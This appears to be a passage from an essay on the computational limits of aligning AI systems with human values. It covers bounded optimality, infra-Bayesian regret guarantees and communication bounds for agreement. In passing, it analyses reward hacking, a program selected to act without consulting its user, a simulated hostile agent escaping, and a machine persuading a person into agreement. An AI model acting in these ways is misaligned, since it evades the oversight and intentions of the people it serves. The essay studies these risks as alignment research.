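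If people make moral judgements by a quick procedure, a machine that knows the procedure can simulate it quickly to get the likelihood, which would make one part of the ideal agent's work easier.

Inferring a person's values from their judgements could still be hard, because a computation that is easy in one direction may be hard in reverse. In networks like the one for the lentil stew, predicting behaviour from traits is easy, but computing the exact probability of a trait from behaviour is #P-hard.

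The machine could try to copy people's judgements without interpreting them, but this can be hard too. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that if certain problems in cryptography are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the output of every small logical formula noticeably better than by guessing. Their proof uses formulas that conceal a code, and human morality is presumably more regular. Children learn to predict what other people will consider unfair, which is good evidence that the ordinary cases are learnable, at least for a learner that starts with human assumptions.

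Planning remains hard even when the judgements are easy, as in the cooking version of 3-SAT. Quick human judgements do help with checking, since the machine can propose a plan and ask people whether they approve. This works as long as people can see what the plan would lead to.

Stenseke mentions a self-driving ambulance as a machine that has to make good ethical decisions quickly. A paramedic can tell at a glance whether it should drive through a particular red light, so its designers can use such judgements as a target. The designers of a machine that makes hundred-year plans for a city can't do this, because nobody can judge such a plan at a glance. If they instead use what people would think after working through all the plan's consequences, the machine has to predict the result of a computation that no person could finish.

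## Standards that count the cost of computing

Restricting the inputs makes the ideal agent's problem smaller without changing the definition of ideal. Designers can also change that definition to account for the time and memory an agent uses.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compare four standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, as if thinking took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent with metalevel rationality picks the best way to think before each action, but picking it is often harder than the original problem. They recommend the fourth standard, bounded optimality, which applies to the agent's program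 instead of its actions or thoughts.

Let M be a machine, 𝓛 the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability of facing environment E. The value V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E, including the effects of any delay. A bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

This formula maximizes only over programs that the machine can run, whereas the original ideal maximizes over all policies, including those that no program could compute in time. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must meet the standard.

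Suppose a person will start cooking at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the assistant must then act on the best answer it has. In the table, "quality" means the expected reward from acting on a procedure's answer.

| Program | Time | Quality | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 1 s | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Careful estimate | 5 s | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Exact posterior | 12 s | 1 | 0 |
| Quick guess, then careful estimate | 6 s | 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.61 |

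The last program has an answer worth 0.5 for five of the ten seconds and one worth 0.9 for four, so its average over the ten seconds is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.61. The exact posterior would be the highest-quality answer, but computing it always takes too long.

Russell and Subramanian give a method for building the best sequence of such procedures. They prove that some optimal sequence runs its procedures in increasing order of quality, which leaves 2ⁿ sequences to consider for n procedures. The method uses a table of partial results to avoid trying them all. They tested it on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. With 40 neural networks to choose from, there are about a trillion sequences, but the method needs around 1.3 million steps. At the best letter rate, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on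 the same hardware.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small improvement to the code can make yesterday's best program suboptimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore define an asymptotic version. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

$$V^{*}(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^{*}(l',M,n)$$

where V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. The program has to do as well as any rival once it gets a fixed increase in speed.

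One of their constructions handles deadlines that the designers don't know. The machine runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If the deadline is five seconds, the eight-second program is at least as good as any program designed for five. The machine finishes that program after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of computing, or 3.75 seconds if it is four times faster. The doubling sequence never needs more than four times the deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed is always enough.

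For an ordinary problem with a right answer, an algorithm meets this standard exactly when its running time grows as slowly as possible, up to a constant factor. Proving that a 3-SAT algorithm meets it would require proving that no other algorithm's running time grows more slowly, and nobody knows how to do that. The standard can also favour a program as impractical as OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, because n₀ can be as large as necessary.

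### Who searches for the program

Finding the best program may itself be intractable. Eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for agents much more complex than their mail sorter. Finding the best short plan for a POMDP, which is NP^PP-complete, is the same kind of search, but with a limit on the plan's length instead of its running time.

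One reply is that designers can do this search in advance, on larger machines and over months, so the assistant never has to. Russell and Subramanian put learning outside the agent in this way. They prove that if training finds procedures within ε of the best ones and estimates their quality to within ε′, the resulting program probably falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε′. In the kitchen example, with errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the assistant would probably achieve at least 0.57, compared with an optimum of 0.61.

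Searching for the best program in advance doesn't make the search tractable, and training isn't guaranteed to find the best program in a large set. Designers can still use the standard to compare the programs they have by simulating each one and measuring its average value.

These standards need a utility function to score programs. Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer specifies it, but an assistant that must infer people's values isn't given one. Russell's 2019 principles for beneficial machines drop this assumption. Bounded optimality is compatible with these principles if every simulated environment contains a person whose values, represented by a parameter θ, are hidden from the program but determine its score. The best program then has to help people with many different values, but it doesn't have to compute a posterior over θ.

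This changes what designers would choose in the off-switch example. The agent that drew five samples from its posterior had an average reward of −0.38. A program that computes nothing and always defers to the person gets 0.66, so designers who compare whole programs would prefer it. But if their simulations leave out the bad case, acting without consulting the person scores 1 and deferring scores 0.73, so the search selects a program that doesn't consult the person. A mistake in the designers' distribution over environments has the same effect as a bad prior in the machine.

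Bounded optimality also makes an assistant harder to understand. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane", so designers may be unable to tell from the program why the assistant defers or when it would stop deferring.

### Guarantees about regret

A regret guarantee limits how much less reward an agent can get than a benchmark, such as an agent that knows which world it is in. The limit holds in every world on some list. An agent can have this guarantee without being the best program. The assistant that served an unknown guest at most nine bad dinners had a guarantee of this kind.

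Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at a small group called CORAL, wants to build a mathematical theory of agents around such guarantees. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and lists what would have to change. An agent should have a guarantee for each world it considers, not just for its average performance across them, because people live in only one world. An efficient algorithm should also be able to achieve that guarantee. Known algorithms meet both requirements for MDPs with few states and for some larger MDPs with a simple structure, but Kosoy considers none of these models rich enough to describe the real world.

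Some worlds are simple to describe but slow to learn. Suppose a person likes exactly one combination of 20 optional ingredients and rejects every other dish without comment. Their taste can be described in 20 bits, but an assistant that has to guess needs to try about half a million dishes on average. Faster computing doesn't help, because each rejection rules out only one combination. Kosoy suggests treating such arbitrary details as random, so that the benchmark doesn't have them built in either.

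A further difficulty is that an efficient agent can consider only worlds it can compute with, and the real world, which includes people and other machines, is unlikely to be one of them. Kosoy's answer, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. A hypothesis Ψ is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values a plan with reward f by its expected reward under the worst of them:

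$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

With the rewards from the first kitchen example, an assistant might know only that the probability of an omelette is at least 0.6. Heating the pan then guarantees an expected reward of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, since the remaining probability might all be on soup. Asking guarantees 4, so the assistant asks. If it knew that the probability was at least 0.95, it would heat the pan, which would guarantee 4.65.

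In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), low regret means that if several incomplete hypotheses are true of the world, the agent's average reward will be comparable to or better than the best that any of them could guarantee. The agent doesn't need a complete model of the person, but it gives up rewards that are likely but not guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't apply to false hypotheses.

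### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Traps rule out ordinary regret guarantees. Suppose one of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to none, and an assistant has no way to tell which is which. Whichever action it chooses, it has the largest possible regret in one of the two possible worlds. Designers could instead ask for the best average result across those worlds, but the example of the guest who never returns showed that finding it is NP-hard.

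*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes two main ways to deal with this. In the first, the expanding safety envelope, the agent starts with actions that its designers already know to be safe, and by trying them it may discover that others are safe too. A kitchen assistant might begin by only fetching ingredients and learn from the person's reactions which ones it may add to the pan. The benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have found to be safe in this way. The agent misses any benefits that it could discover only by taking a risk. Kosoy also expects that with a rich set of hypotheses the agent could identify safe actions only approximately.

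The second proposal is a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their results. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can usually recover from mistakes there and use what it learns to plan more carefully in the outside world. The agent's plans could improve as it computes more, though the NP-hardness would remain. Kosoy points out that an agent that assumes computing is always harmless might simulate a hostile agent that then escapes.

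Kosoy's proposal for alignment itself, superimitation, is closer to the original ideal. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the machine would identify the user and infer the user's utility function. It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses. Kosoy presents this as a description of what to optimize and hopes that an efficient algorithm, not yet known, can approximate it.

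The proposal also depends on an answer to Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's values. Kosoy answers it by measuring how well a utility function accounts for a person's behaviour and penalizing contrived explanations. A function that rewards whatever the person does then gets no credit, because it takes as long to describe as the behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that, for an ideal agent, this measure would determine the utility function almost uniquely. According to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

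In 2023 Kosoy wrote that most of the work was still ahead, and that remains true in 2026. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extended a general theory of regret to incomplete hypotheses, with bounds that Kosoy described as "not quite as tight" in the announcement, *New Paper*. These bounds limit lost reward, and a separate argument would be needed to show that computing time is also limited.

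In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents, but it handles only problems in which its choices don't affect the situations it faces next, so it never has to plan ahead or avoid a trap.

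The effort is also small. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in a year. The team still lists traps among its main research topics. The request raised no money.

### The cost of communicating values

An assistant may also need a lot of information from people, however fast it computes. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies this cost by treating alignment as agreement. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective f_j gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

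$$\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]|\le\varepsilon\,\big)>1-\delta$$

where 𝔼ᵢ is the average according to agent i's beliefs after the conversation. Aaronson studied this kind of approximate agreement in *The Complexity of Agreement* for agents who start with the same prior. Nayebi drops that assumption.

Nayebi's main lower bound holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. In the worst case, they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

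$$M\,N^{2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a dinner's score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one known only to the person and the other only to the assistant. They want to agree on the score within 0.01 with a probability of at least 0.9. For any message from the person, they agree only if the person's number lies in some interval of length 0.04. With t bits, the person can send 2ᵗ messages, which cover at most 0.04 × 2ᵗ of the possibilities. They therefore need at least five bits to reach 0.9.

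Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but at five bits per objective, a million independent objectives would take only about five million bits. A computer can send that in a moment, although a person answering one yes-or-no question a second would need 58 days. The number of bits grows exponentially only if the number of separate objectives does. Human values also overlap, unlike the objectives in the proof. If a million objectives all depend on the same 100 yes-or-no traits, a person who knows their own traits can communicate everything relevant in 100 bits.

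The factor N² is doubtful too. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, counts the communication for every pair of agents separately in its proof, although one message can inform many pairs. Suppose ten agents each know one term of a sum like the one above. Five bits for each of the 45 pairs would make 225 bits. But if every agent broadcasts its number to the nearest 64th of the range, which takes six bits, all ten agree within 0.01 after 60 bits. An assistant also has no obvious need to agree with every other assistant, as long as it agrees with the people it serves.

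For certain kinds of conversation, Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound that also grows in proportion to D, the number of states. With 100 yes-or-no traits, D is 2¹⁰⁰, which makes the bound prohibitively large. The bound applies to agents that first use a particular method to work out a common prior and whose beliefs change only moderately with each bit they receive. It doesn't rule out better ways of communicating.

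### Agents that have to sample

Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that estimate one another's beliefs by drawing samples. For two such agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, the upper bound on the number of sampling and scoring operations needed to reach agreement has about 19 trillion digits. The bound shows that the agents will agree eventually, but they may need far fewer operations.

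The lower bound for this method concerns rare events. If two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before they can start the conversation. Nayebi sets ν to about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D. With 30 states, that is about 10¹³ samples, although a computer could list all 30 states instantly. The number is so large because the event is rare and the agents rely on samples to find it.

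From this, Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a machine gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that undirected sampling misses rare states. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of 10⁻¹³ in the agents' beliefs changes an average score by at most about that much. This change matters only if the designers set an extremely small tolerance or evaluate the rare event separately. They should do so for disasters, as the off-switch example showed. Nayebi advises testing the situations that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover every state equally.

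Critics could reject the framework's assumptions that agents update by Bayes' rule, report honestly, and know what kinds of information the others have. Nayebi argues that relaxing these assumptions can only make alignment harder. This is true of allowing noise or deception, but the lower bounds apply to the worst possible objectives and priors, and real ones may be much easier. Nayebi's 2025 version lists some easier cases, including those with few tasks and those where beliefs form a network of small treewidth.

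Agreement is also an incomplete test of alignment. A person and a machine can agree on an objective's average score and still disagree about which action is best, unless the designers make the choice of action one of the objectives. They can also agree because the machine has persuaded the person. Nayebi assumes that the machine moves towards what the person already prefers, but the definition of agreement doesn't require this.

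### Communicating values and computing with them

The amount of communication and the amount of computation a task needs can vary independently. Suppose a person has arbitrarily rated each of 2¹⁰⁰ possible meals good or bad. Describing the ratings takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits in general, even if the listener has unlimited computing power. Now suppose 100 dinner guests each have three wishes about which of 100 ingredients to include or leave out, and each guest is satisfied if at least one wish is met. They can describe everything they want in about 2,400 bits, but finding a dish that satisfies them all is a 3-SAT problem, which further communication about their wishes doesn't make easier.

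The same distinction applies to earlier results. The entropy bound on rejected offers measures how much an assistant has to learn about a goal, while the limit of 1 − 1/e in repeated assistance games comes from the difficulty of computing a good code.

Nobody's brain can store 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated ratings. A person's values must therefore have a far shorter description, at least if they depend only on what is in the brain, although the person may not be able to put that description into words. This makes it unlikely that conveying any one person's values would take an exponential amount of communication. But even when the description is short, inferring the values from behaviour or planning how to satisfy them can still be computationally intractable.
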